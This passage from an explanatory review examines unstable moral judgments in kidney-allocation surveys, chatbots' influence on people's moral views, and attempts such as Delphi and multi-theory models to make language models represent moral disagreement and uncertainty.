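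If two models agree on 80 per cent of the comparisons and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A value of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than by chance. Stability fell as the time between two sessions grew, but the correlation was weak, at −0.12.

Models can differ even if the person has not changed, because 60 answers are too few to determine her weights exactly. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect with simulated respondents who followed one fixed list of rules without error. In their second study, models fitted to different sessions of such a respondent agreed on 89 per cent of comparisons, and those fitted to different sessions of a real person agreed on 80 per cent. The small number of answers could therefore account for roughly half of the disagreement between a real person's models.

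Models of two different people agreed on 73 per cent, only slightly below the rate at which people agreed with themselves. A fair comparison would probably show a larger gap, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so were more precise.

### Learning or getting tired

Keswani and colleagues divided their participants at the median of both measures, which gave four groups.

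| Repeated answers | Session models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features from the start and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then narrowed them down in the same way |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and shifted weight between them |

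A median split puts about half the sample in each group whatever the data, so the group sizes do not show how many people are unstable in any absolute sense.

The choices of the first two groups can be explained in two ways. Suppose a woman weighs dependents, waiting time and years of life in the first session, but considers only years of life by the last. She may have learned from dozens of cases that this is what she really cares about, or she may have tired of reading eight features per patient and taken a shortcut. A machine should follow her last answers if she has learned something, but her first answers if she is tired. Keswani and colleagues cannot tell which happened, because both explanations predict the same choices. They describe this as a basic limitation of learning from choices alone.

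People who completed all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. These ratings differed most from the fitted weights in the two groups with stable answers, apparently because people in those groups named more features than they had used. This slightly favours the shortcut explanation, since someone who had concluded that only years of life matter would presumably have said so. But the difference between the groups was only borderline significant, and it disappeared when people ranked the features instead of rating them.

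A study of other dilemmas suggests that much of the instability comes from neither learning nor fatigue. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to rate six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five, and to rate them again about a week later. On average, 14 per cent of the ratings moved from one side of the scale to the other. Fatigue is an unlikely cause, since each session had only six short dilemmas.

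When 241 of the participants answered for a third time, those who had already switched sides on a dilemma were more likely than others to switch again. This would be surprising if they had switched for good reasons, because such changes should last. Only 16 per cent said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind on any of them, and these people accounted for about 19 per cent of the switches. The true share may be higher, because people do not always remember why they changed their minds. Kidney surveys also give people far more practice, and so more opportunity to learn.

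### How well a model can predict an unstable person

Keswani and colleagues trained three kinds of model to predict their participants' choices. Two were neural networks fitted to one person at a time. The third was GPT-2, an early language model, which they trained on half of everybody's answers. One of the neural networks had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. With GPT-2 the gap was only 5 points, but GPT-2 did worse than the other models for every group. In three of four tests, errors in the most unstable group also increased with the number of questions since training.

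Some of these errors are unavoidable. Suppose a person chooses patient A 85 per cent of the time and nothing in the data explains the exceptions. The best a model can do is predict A every time, which is right 85 per cent of the time. A model that imitated her by predicting B in a random 15 per cent of cases would be right only about 75 per cent of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). No model given only the two patients' details can predict her individual answers with more than 85 per cent accuracy, however much data it has.

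A higher error rate therefore does not prove that a model misrepresents someone's views. If stable people departed from their usual answers 4 per cent of the time and unstable people 20 per cent, a perfect model of each group's usual answers would still produce a gap in error rates of exactly 0.16. Such inconsistency may also help to explain why the flexible models of Cousins and colleagues hardly outperformed a linear one. If it keeps accuracy near 90 per cent, a better model of people's reasoning can improve predictions only slightly.

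Instability in individual answers does not necessarily average out when a machine serves a whole population, because one side may waver more than the other. Suppose 60 per cent of people usually favour patient A and 40 per cent patient B. If everyone gives the opposite answer 15 per cent of the time, A gets 57 per cent of the votes and still wins. But if A's supporters do so 20 per cent of the time and B's supporters never do, A gets only 48 per cent and loses. In one of Boerstler and colleagues' cases, the more popular patient received 52.9 per cent of all answers, while individuals departed from their own usual choice about 14 per cent of the time. The margin was small enough that the result could depend on which side wavers more.

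### How twenty people reasoned about kidneys

Keswani and colleagues' interviews with 20 Americans partly explain such answers. The interviewers asked participants to imagine being community members on a hospital committee writing rules for allocating kidneys. Each participant discussed three pairs of patients and explained their choices. Two of the pairs were the same for everyone and came from Boerstler and colleagues' study, where many people had changed their answers. The interviewees split 14 to 6 on one of these pairs and 12 to 8 on the other.

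People often began by deciding what to ignore. One participant noticed that two patients differed by two years on the waiting list, judged that too little to matter and based the choice on years of life instead. Others gave a feature more or less importance depending on the rest of the case. Two people said dependents counted only if the children, or the patient, were young. Another gave waiting time more weight in the third pair than in the second because the patients in the third were more alike in other respects. A weighted sum, by contrast, counts a year of waiting the same in every pair.

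When features conflicted, some people added up points for each patient, which is close to what a linear model does. Others went by a single feature. One participant put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. This is a clear rule, but no set of scores can reproduce it. Suppose "close" means within five years, and consider three patients:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
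|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 16 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 2 |

A and B would gain a similar number of years, so the rule selects B, who has more dependents. B and C would also gain a similar number, so it selects C over B for the same reason. But A would gain eight years more than C, so it selects A over C. These choices form a cycle, so any model that gives each patient one score must get at least one of them wrong.

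A person who followed this rule would answer a given pair the same way every time. But the weights that best fit her answers would depend on which random pairs she got in each session, so her models might differ between sessions. She could then be among the 49 people with stable answers and unstable models without having changed her mind.

Other participants really were unsettled. Two changed their minds about dependents when the interviewers asked for their reasons. A third had said that a patient's working hours should not matter, but then noticed using them as a sign of quality of life. Six of the 20 lacked confidence in their judgments, and some of them wanted more information about the patients. Respondents who guess the missing details may guess differently next time, and the survey would then record a change in their values when only their assumptions about the patient had changed.

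Near the end, the interviewers described five ways of deciding, such as following one's gut or using if-then rules. Many people said that weighting each feature best described their own approach, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. The weights in a fitted model may therefore be more precise than anything the person had in mind.

Twenty interviews cannot show how common each way of reasoning is. People may also describe their reasoning as more orderly than it was, and the researchers note that many participants confused their own strategy with the policy they would recommend.

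### Answers that move towards a machine's

People form their moral views partly through others, and some now discuss moral questions with AI systems. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports an early experiment with 767 Americans. ChatGPT argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one person to save five, depending on how the researchers worded the question. In two studies with 1,925 people, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found that such advice influenced people about as much as an expert's did, though not on every kind of decision.

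Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, compared an AI's influence with pressure from other people. They gave 165 participants in Moscow 18 moral dilemmas and divided them into four groups:

- The control group answered without hearing anyone else's opinion.
- The human group joined a video call with six actors, who all gave the same scripted answers.
- The AI group heard answers from what they believed was an autonomous AI system.
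- The AI reasoning group heard the same kind of voice give its answers with a sentence or two of moral justification.

The "AI" was a set of robotic voice recordings that an assistant played at the right moment. In 12 of the dilemmas, the actors or the voice gave answers that went against what most people consider right.

The team measured how far participants' answers were from the expected ones, so lower numbers mean more conformity. The average distance was 1.56 when the AI gave no reasons, 1.23 when it gave reasons, and 1.12 with the human majority. The last two did not differ significantly, but with only about 40 people per group, this is weak evidence that they are equal. The paper also describes its measure in two incompatible ways and does not test these groups against the control group, so the size of the AI's influence is uncertain. The difference between the two AI groups is better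 evidence that giving reasons made the AI more persuasive.

Participants also wrote down their answers privately. The spoken and written answers differed in 56 per cent of cases in the human group and 2.6 per cent in the AI reasoning group. Many people apparently went along with the actors only in public, whereas those who agreed with the AI's reasons also did so in private.

This influence can last. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a real chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. When it argued for leniency, the average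 rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately afterwards and to 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of four other acts, which participants discussed with a neutral chatbot, did not change significantly.

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, which weakens the design because extreme ratings tend to move that way when people answer again, even without persuasion. The neutral acts included both high and low ratings, so this movement could have cancelled out in their average. Teng and colleagues report that a further analysis rules this explanation out, but an experiment that assigned the direction of the argument at random would be more convincing.

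If machines influence people's moral answers, a survey taken after a machine is in use will partly record that influence. Suppose 55 per cent of people favour option X, so a machine adopts X and recommends it. If a tenth of the remaining opponents change their minds before each new survey, support rises to 60, 64 and then 67 per cent. The designers might take this growing consensus as proof that they had chosen well. Nobody has yet observed this with a machine built on survey weights, and the experiments used scripted or deliberately persuasive systems. An AI may also change someone's mind by giving a good reason, so its involvement alone does not make the new view suspect. The worry is that people seem to be persuaded whichever side the AI argues for.

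### What better surveys could fix

When people's answers are unstable, designers can ask the same question more than once. If someone gives her usual answer 85 per cent of the time, the majority of five independent answers will match it 97 per cent of the time. For someone who gives it only 60 per cent of the time, the figure is 68 per cent. Designers can also learn from repetition which answers they can rely on. Boerstler and colleagues think a single survey is enough when the choices are clear or when 80 to 90 per cent stability is acceptable, but not for policies on matters as grave as who gets a kidney.

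Repeating a survey does not settle how designers should handle a real change of mind. Averaging a person's old and new weights may produce a view she never held. Repeated surveys are also demanding for participants. Only 132 of the 1,227 people who passed Keswani and colleagues' attention checks completed five valid sessions, and those who persist may differ from those who drop out. Stable answers also do not prove that a view is a person's own. The effects of Teng and colleagues' chatbot lasted at least two weeks, so the altered ratings would have looked stable in a survey repeated over that period.

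Statistical methods can reduce the damage that noise does to the weights. A simple version assumes that people give the opposite of their intended answer with some probability ε. If P is the probability that someone intends to choose patient A, the probability that the survey records A is

P_recorded = (1 − ε) × P + ε × (1 − P)

With ε at 0.15 and A recorded 80 per cent of the time, P is 0.65 / 0.70, or about 93 per cent. The correction keeps slips from making a strong preference look weak. But it needs a good estimate of ε, and instability is much higher in hard cases than in easy ones, so a single value will be wrong for many questions. It also treats every departure from the preferred answer as an error, including those that result from learning. Other methods, which give recent answers more weight, suit people who are learning but would favour the least careful answers from people who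 are tiring. None of these methods can predict single answers more accurately than a person's own inconsistency allows.

Choices alone cannot show why a respondent stops using a feature. If researchers ask for her reasons, she can say whether she now thinks the feature is irrelevant or just got tired of reading it. Reasons can also reveal thresholds, guesses about missing facts, and whether someone counts drinking as a medical risk or as a fault. They are less useful for finding exact weights, which the interviewees could not give. People can also be wrong about how they made their decisions, so researchers would need to check their accounts against their choices.

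Time to deliberate before answering should help people who have never thought about kidney allocation. But more time alone may not be enough, since people took longer to give unstable answers than stable ones. Keswani and colleagues suggest combining discussion with citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of people learns about an issue and tries to agree on a policy. An assembly can supply missing facts and bring out objections that don't come up in a survey. It also exposes people to the kind of group pressure that Venerina and colleagues created with six actors, so members should record their answers privately as well as speak in the group.

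For people who start without a settled view, deliberation forms a view instead of uncovering one. That view may be better than a hasty answer, but it will depend partly on who led the discussion and what information the participants received. Two assemblies drawn from the same town could reach different but equally stable conclusions about who should get a kidney.

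## Using language models to represent moral disagreement

Members of a citizens' assembly can discuss any case they can describe, but the choice models in the previous sections accept only the features their designers listed. The Dutch model, for example, cannot rank a road policy that also pollutes a river. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, are not limited to a list of features. So some researchers train them on written moral judgments, or ask them moral questions directly, instead of estimating a weight for each feature.

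Using a language model makes open-ended cases possible, but citizens can't inspect it as they can the Dutch classes, which have only a few weights. A language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers that mean nothing individually. Its training text also comes from countless people in unknown proportions, whereas Martinho and colleagues knew who their 99 commuters were. If the model gives varying answers to a moral question, the variation may come from disagreement among people, from the wording of the question or from chance.

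### Delphi and its moral textbook

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, was an early attempt to teach a language model everyday morality. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, supplied by paid online workers (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Delphi answered that "killing a bear" is wrong, that killing one to save a child is okay, and that killing one to please a child is wrong. In an ordinary choice experiment, the designer would have to think of each of these purposes in advance.

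The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports that Delphi's answers to new cases matched people's judgments 92.8 per cent of the time. The general-purpose models GPT-3 and GPT-4, given no examples, reached 60.2 and 79.5 per cent. But this test doesn't measure whether Delphi can distinguish questions on which nearly everyone agrees from questions that divide people. Delphi had a neutral category for actions that people may decide for themselves, but the team merged it with the morally good category when calculating some of its scores.

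People asked Delphi more than four million questions. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors easily got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and within days the website added a disclaimer. Delphi also rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful.

Jiang and colleagues later measured the bias using statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of these statements overall and 6 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. Adding one word, to make "should have the right", reduced the overall figure to 0.2 per cent. Delphi may have treated the first wording partly as a description of how the world is.

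The team tried two remedies, deciding in each case what needed correcting. First, it collected new judgments on questions from the public website, many of them about gender and race, which reduced the 1.3 per cent to 0.7. Second, it combined Delphi's answers with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". This hybrid did 3.7 points better on questions designed to trip Delphi up but 2 points worse on ordinary ones.

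### An average without a sample

*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) argues that systems like Delphi are "unsafe at any accuracy". One of its objections is that the training data mix moral judgments with other kinds of judgment. For example, Delphi's answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "It's bad", which is presumably health advice.

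Talat and colleagues object mainly to averaging moral views. They deny that morality is like guessing the weight of an ox, where the average of many guesses can be very close to the truth. In parts of Europe, most people hold prejudices against Roma, and a model that learned the average view there would learn the prejudice. They add that a society's ethics develop through debate, whereas nobody can argue with a program or hold it responsible for its verdict.

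The objection to averaging applies equally to the Moral Machine and the kidney surveys. The more specific problem with Delphi is that it gives only a verdict, such as "It's wrong". A survey report gives a percentage and describes the sample, so readers can see that 30 per cent disagreed and that all the respondents were American. Talat and colleagues accept that a model like Delphi could at best reproduce the spread of answers that a poll of the same people would give. Fewer of their objections would apply to a program that reported this spread and said who the people were. The 2025 paper goes part of the way by describing Delphi as a system that predicts the judgments of American participants, mostly educated and white, but Delphi still outputs a single verdict.

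### Reading uncertainty from varying answers

Another approach is to ask a language model the same question many times and treat the variation in its answers as its uncertainty. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, did this with 28 models and 1,367 scenarios, each with two possible actions. About half of the scenarios had an obvious right choice, such as one about whether to stop for a pedestrian. The others were harder, such as one about whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life.

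The team worded every question in six ways, using three templates and both orders of the two actions, and collected several answers to each version. They measured the spread of the answers by their entropy:

H = −Σ_a p(a) × log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the proportion of answers that choose action a. With two actions, H is 0 if the model always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each action half the time.

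Models can split their choices evenly in different ways. One model might pick at random, while another always picks whichever action comes first.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses "assist" when it comes first | 50% | 100% |
| Chooses "assist" when it comes second | 50% | 0% |
| Chooses "assist" overall | 50% | 50% |
| Entropy of all answers together | 1 | 1 |
| Average entropy within one wording | 1 | 0 |
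| Consistency across wordings | 1 | 0 |

The last row is 1 minus the average divergence between the answers to each wording and the answers overall. With these definitions, the total entropy is the sum of the entropy within wordings and the inconsistency between them. Only the entropy within wordings could represent moral uncertainty. Model B's answers about assisted suicide depend only on the layout of the question, so they show no moral uncertainty.

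Scherrer and colleagues found that most models chose the commonsense action in the obvious cases and gave divided answers in the hard ones, as we would hope. But some models were uncertain even in obvious cases because their answers depended on the wording. In the hard cases, some models had clear preferences, and GPT-4, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM 2 agreed especially often. The companies may have trained them on similar text with similar methods, so this agreement is not good evidence that people agree.

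The result also depends on which wordings the researcher includes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tried a wider range of wordings in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) judged whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was to blame.

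Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5 per cent of the verdicts. This is hardly more than chance, since 4 to 13 per cent of verdicts changed when the models were given the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view and without the forum's jargon altered 24.3 per cent. The format of the task mattered even more. In one format, the models had to explain their verdict before giving it, and in another, the instructions were in a separate message. The verdicts in these two formats agreed only 67.6 per cent of the time. For that test, the researchers chose equal numbers of cases with each of the four verdicts, which may have given them more contested cases than usual.

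Verdicts changed most often in morally ambiguous cases, so the variation partly shows which cases are hard. But adding a sentence saying that most people blamed the narrator made the models more likely to do so too. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such tests, warns that the results do not necessarily reveal stable moral beliefs. It describes a study in which models adapted their moral justifications to whatever political identity the question mentioned.

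The amount of variation also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. If an answer has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose a model choosing between two actions picks one of them 70 per cent of the time at temperature 1, the setting in Scherrer and colleagues' study. At 0.4, the setting van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, it would pick that action 89 per cent of the time. The logit formula has the same scale problem, but here an engineer sets the amount of noise deliberately. Anyone who used these percentages as credences could therefore change the credences by changing the temperature.

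### Nine models and one kidney

Comparing a model's answers with those of real people tests more directly whether it represents human disagreement. For *Who Gets the Kidney?*, John Dickerson and three colleagues gave nine language models 14 pairs of patients from McElfresh and colleagues' research. They asked each model about every pair 60 times at temperature 1. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and three versions of Gemini (1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro). All date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

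The table shows how often an answer went against the most common choice. The paper gives no figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Respondents | Minority answers |
|---|---|
| Humans | 17.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2% |

"The most common choice" seems to mean the model's most common choice, not people's. When patients differed only in their number of dependents, Claude 3.5 Haiku, unlike most people, favoured the patient with fewer. Its figure would be higher if those answers counted.

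The human and model figures are not quite comparable, because the human figure measures disagreement between many people, while each model's figure measures how often one program departs from its usual answer. A single person who answered 60 times would also vary less than a group. The paper responds that a hospital would use one model for many decisions, so the model's answers should be as varied as the population's. This is a good reply if the model is meant to represent a population, but the figures do not show that a model is more certain than an individual person would be.

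Similar results come from other dilemmas. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that larger models come close to the average preferences in the Moral Machine data but exaggerate them, so that where people leaned one way, the models almost always chose that way.

The models also weighed the patients' features differently from people. The team repeated Freedman and colleagues' comparison of eight patient profiles, which differ in age, drinking and general health. All the models agreed with people about the two best and two worst profiles. Among the other four, many models gave drinking more weight than age, whereas people did the reverse. Regardless of the other features, both DeepSeek models favoured the younger patient, and Llama and Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the lighter drinker. People were more flexible and sometimes preferred an older patient to a younger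 one who drank heavily and had had cancer. In several of the controversial cases from Boerstler and colleagues' study, most models chose the patient that most people had rejected.

Offering the models a coin flip made little difference. People had used it for about 30 per cent of their answers, but the models rarely did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most. The team then replaced the coin with other ways to avoid choosing, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". Some models' answers changed slightly, but indecision remained rare.

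### Training on people's decisions

The team also tried to correct the models by fine-tuning them, which means continuing their training on a small set of examples. They used decisions by 132 people, who had each judged 40 pairs. They trained the models on each person's first 30 answers, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the last 10. They did this once with a survey that had no coin option and once with a survey that had one. For comparison, they trained a small neural network and a decision tree (a chain of simple yes-or-no questions) on the same answers. The table shows the percentage of test answers each program predicted correctly.

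| Program | No coin: before | No coin: after | Coin: before | Coin: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54 | 69 | 41 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 74 | 46 | 59 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58 | 77 | 45 | 66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56 | 72 | 41 | 56 |
| Small neural network | – | 77 | – | 67 |
| Decision tree | – | 78 | – | 64 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by up to about 20 points, but the best language model only matched the two simple programs. When three numbers describe each patient, a language model offers no advantage, and a decision tree is much easier to inspect. Language models are more useful for cases that do not fit into a table, but this test did not include any.

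None of the four models ever gave an indecisive answer before fine-tuning. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60 per cent of those answers were on questions where the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than 75 per cent of the cases in which the person had flipped a coin. Guessing might do nearly as well. If people flip a coin on 30 per cent of questions, and a program flips on questions picked at random, 70 per cent of its flips will be on questions where the person made a choice.

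Part of this failure is unavoidable, because people differ in how readily they flip a coin and the models had no information about whose answer they were predicting. A fairer test would check whether the model is undecided more often on the questions that leave more people undecided. But a designer who saw only that the model had learned to give undecided answers could easily overestimate how well it recognises hard cases.

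### One model for each theory

Designers can build disagreement into the system instead of hoping that it will appear in a single model's answers. Takeshita and colleagues trained a separate language model for each of three moral theories and combined their scores using expected choiceworthiness, giving each theory equal credence. The utilitarian model gives a number for well-being, and the deontological model gives a probability that the action is permissible. The virtue model picks the character trait from a list of 695 that best fits the action, then scores how positive that word is.

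These scores have no common unit, so the system equalises their variance within each decision. As we saw, when there are only two options, this removes the information about how much is at stake under each theory. If the three theories also have equal credence, the system follows the majority.

On short everyday cases, the combined system matched commonsense judgments 82.3 per cent of the time, compared with 77.1, 76.5 and 71.5 per cent for the single theories. This improvement may not be due to accounting for moral uncertainty, because combining almost any three imperfect predictors would help. If the three models made their mistakes independently, a majority vote among them would be right about 84 per cent of the time, whether or not the theories behind them concerned ethics.

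The benchmark is also strange, because Takeshita and colleagues chose moral theories partly so that a machine could correct mistakes in common sense, yet the test counts every such correction as an error. The training data follow the theories only loosely. Utilitarianism considers everyone an action affects, but the people who labelled the utilitarian examples rated only the well-being of the person in the sentence.

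In a small comparison, three doctoral students in philosophy judged 14 of the system's 16 answers correct, compared with 13 of Delphi's 16. All three thought neither system would help an expert, because neither gave reasons. The researchers did not test the system on moral dilemmas, where the theories would be most likely to conflict.

### Grouping cases by how people judged them

*Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) describes COMETH, a system that begins with people's judgments instead of theories. The team wrote 300 scenarios, 50 for each of six kinds of action, including stealing, euthanasia and killing to protect someone. The 101 participants, most of them Spanish or French, each responded to 50 scenarios with "blame", "neutral" or "support", so each scenario received about 17 judgments.

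In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. Of the people who judged it, 18 per cent blamed the farmer, 24 per cent were neutral and 59 per cent supported him. COMETH compares this spread with those of earlier scenarios about the same kind of action, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ_r P(r) × ln(P(r) / Q(r))

P(r) is the share of people who gave response r to the new scenario, and Q(r) is the average share in an existing group. The scenario joins the closest group if D is below 0.12 for that group, and otherwise starts a new one. The farmer's case joined a group with 8 per cent blame, 33 per cent neutral and 59 per cent support, for which D is about 0.06. With 17 judgments per scenario, chance alone typically produces a divergence of about this size, so small differences between scenarios mean little.

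A language model then lists features that the scenarios in a group share, such as an armed attacker, and the system learns how strongly each feature predicts each group. For a new scenario, the system picks the most likely group and predicts that group's most common response. This makes its predictions somewhat easier to interpret than a language model's. For example, a user can see that explicit consent makes the system more likely to place a case of euthanasia in a group that most people support.

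COMETH's prediction matched the majority response about 60 per cent of the time. The same language models matched it only about 30 per cent of the time when the researchers asked them directly. With three possible responses, random guessing would match the majority 33 per cent of the time, so the gap reflects the weakness of the direct method more than the strength of COMETH, at least with these prompts and these three open models. The test also leaves out the spread of responses, on which the groups depend, because a scenario with 51 per cent support counts the same as one with 100 per cent. Morlat and colleagues acknowledge that measures of uncertainty or an option to abstain would suit the problem better.

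COMETH groups situations, whereas a latent class model groups people. COMETH can show that a case is contested, but not whether the people who blame the farmer also blame the thief. A designer would need this second piece of information to give each moral outlook a vote.

### A distribution over fifteen theories

In *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026) score each case on how far it fits consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, with the three scores adding up to 1. Their program then assigns the case to one of 15 narrower theories, such as act utilitarianism, Kantian ethics or the ethics of care.

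The team collected 450 cases, 30 for each narrow theory, mostly from online forums, and used the language model DeepSeek to write more where they could not find enough. DeepSeek V3 also supplied the three numbers for every case, after an expert found that its scores agreed with human judgments better than other models' scores did. The program correctly identified the intended theory in 88.89 per cent of test cases, and in 85.56 per cent without the three numbers. All the accuracies in the paper are multiples of one ninetieth, so the test probably contained 90 cases, and the three numbers would have added only three correct answers.

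A score of 0.6 for deontology means that the case's description contains many of the things deontologists care about, such as promises and duties. Although the score resembles a credence, it does not mean that deontology is 60 per cent likely to be true, or that 60 per cent of people would judge the case as deontologists. Two deontologists could also agree that a case is about a promise but disagree about whether to keep it. A machine that used these scores in the expected choiceworthiness formula would give a theory more weight whenever someone described the situation in that theory's vocabulary.

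The program's uncertainty was also adjustable. The team found its answers too spread out and applied a temperature of 0.6, which reduced the average entropy from 1.66 to 0.61. Aijaz and colleagues sensibly suggest sending uncertain cases to a human, but the number of cases a human sees would then depend on the temperature.

### Instructions in ordinary language

Designers can also tell a model in words which considerations to weigh. *MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a list of 37 moral grounds, from rights and care to ways of handling uncertainty. The model picks the grounds that fit the case and the user's language, reasons from them, and answers "yes", "no" or "ambiguous".

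In one test case, a fire chief let his staff take wood from trees they had cut down. The question is whether punishing him would be acceptable to someone who values both ethical public service and forgiveness for honest mistakes. The test is designed so that the correct answer is "ambiguous". The model picked ten grounds but used only two in its reasoning, both in favour of punishment, and answered "yes".

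The list alone improved the overall results of one small model and worsened those of two others. Lee and colleagues then trained each model on examples of its own reasoning that had led to the right answer. This raised the average score on their main test from about 60 to about 64 out of 100. But on another set of cases, one model gave definite answers more often after training, and its score fell.

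Companies that deploy chatbots also rely on written guidance. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to stay uncertain between ethical views instead of adopting a single framework, and by default to keep its own opinions on divisive political issues to itself. The uncertainty is close to the attitude Bogosian recommended for machines, but the constitution doesn't include the credences, the scores for actions or the rule for combining them that his calculation uses. People can read the document and object to it, but they cannot tell from the text how much weight the model will give to each view in a particular case. The studies of wording suggest that this weight may vary with how a user describes the situation.

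In a 2023 experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They then trained a test model on the rules that had broad support. They left out proposals that divided the participants, so the training did not capture where these people disagreed.

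## What the measured uncertainty means and what a machine should do with it

Figures that pass for moral uncertainty can measure different things and give a machine different reasons to act. A figure of 65 per cent may be how often a language model gives the same answer to a moral question, the share of people in a survey who hold a certain view, or a philosopher's confidence that the view is right. Martinho and colleagues call their machine "morally uncertain" but leave the meaning of moral uncertainty in artificial decisions to further research.

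### Five meanings of the same number

| Meaning | Example | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | An official is 65 per cent confident that safety matters more than travel time | Better moral arguments |
| Disagreement in a population | 65 of 100 commuters put safety first and 35 put time first | People changing their minds |
| Hesitation within a person | A commuter cannot decide, or answers differently next week | Time, information or discussion |
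| Statistical error | A survey of 99 commuters finds a share of 65 per cent, but the true share could be 55 or 75 | A larger sample |
| No determinate answer | Neither policy is better, and they are not equally good either | Nothing, so someone has to decide |

Suppose two towns of 100 people each have to judge whether quicker journeys are worth two more deaths a year. In the first town, 50 people are certain the answer is yes and 50 are certain it is no, so the town is divided but nobody is uncertain. In the second town, everyone is uncertain and agrees that the two answers are equally likely to be right. If a survey forces a choice and people in the second town pick at random, it will find a roughly even split in both towns. Surveying the same people repeatedly would reveal the difference, because only those in the second town would change their answers.

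In both cases, a designer cannot infer from the split how confident she should be. She may know an argument the residents have never heard, and even a third town whose residents all agreed could be wrong.

Unlike the Dutch survey, these surveys reached everyone, so they have no sampling error. If we use the published standard error for the efficient class and hold the other class score fixed, the efficient class could plausibly make up between 11 and 39 per cent of commuters. A survey of 10,000 people would shrink this range to about a tenth of its width, but it would not change how much commuters disagree.

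Some comparisons may have no determinate answer. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) borrow the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par". Someone torn between careers in law and music may stay torn when the law firm adds €100 to its offer. If the careers had been exactly equal in value, the extra money should have settled the matter. Dobbe and colleagues object that MacAskill's approach excludes such cases by requiring one option to be better than, worse than or equal to the other. A machine that averages scores would rank the careers without indicating that the choice was unusual.

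A person can also give weight to several theories without doubting any of them. In *Meta normativity*, Corrêa and de Oliveira describe someone who wants to maximise well-being but accepts strict rules against lying or murdering children. She has merged utilitarian and Kantian ideas into one view and may be completely sure of it. The averaged Dutch machine acts on a single set of weights, so it resembles her more than it resembles someone in doubt.

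Even credences do not capture all moral uncertainty. In *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2025) points out that people can also be unsure how to frame a problem. For example, an official may wonder whether a road policy is a trade-off between costs and benefits or an imposition of risk on people who never agreed to it. She is then unsure which theories are relevant, and a list of probabilities for each theory does not express that doubt.

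### From a class share to a credence

Martinho and colleagues note that class shares fit the formal role of credences because they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. But these properties are not enough to make the shares probabilities, because the proportions of a household budget spent on rent, food and other items have them too.

Treating shares as credences might still make sense if people's moral judgments are evidence of what is right. In that case, we can calculate what our credence should be. Suppose that one of two views is correct, that we start with no preference between them, and that each respondent independently picks the correct one with probability q. If a people choose the first view and b choose the second, the odds in favour of the first are

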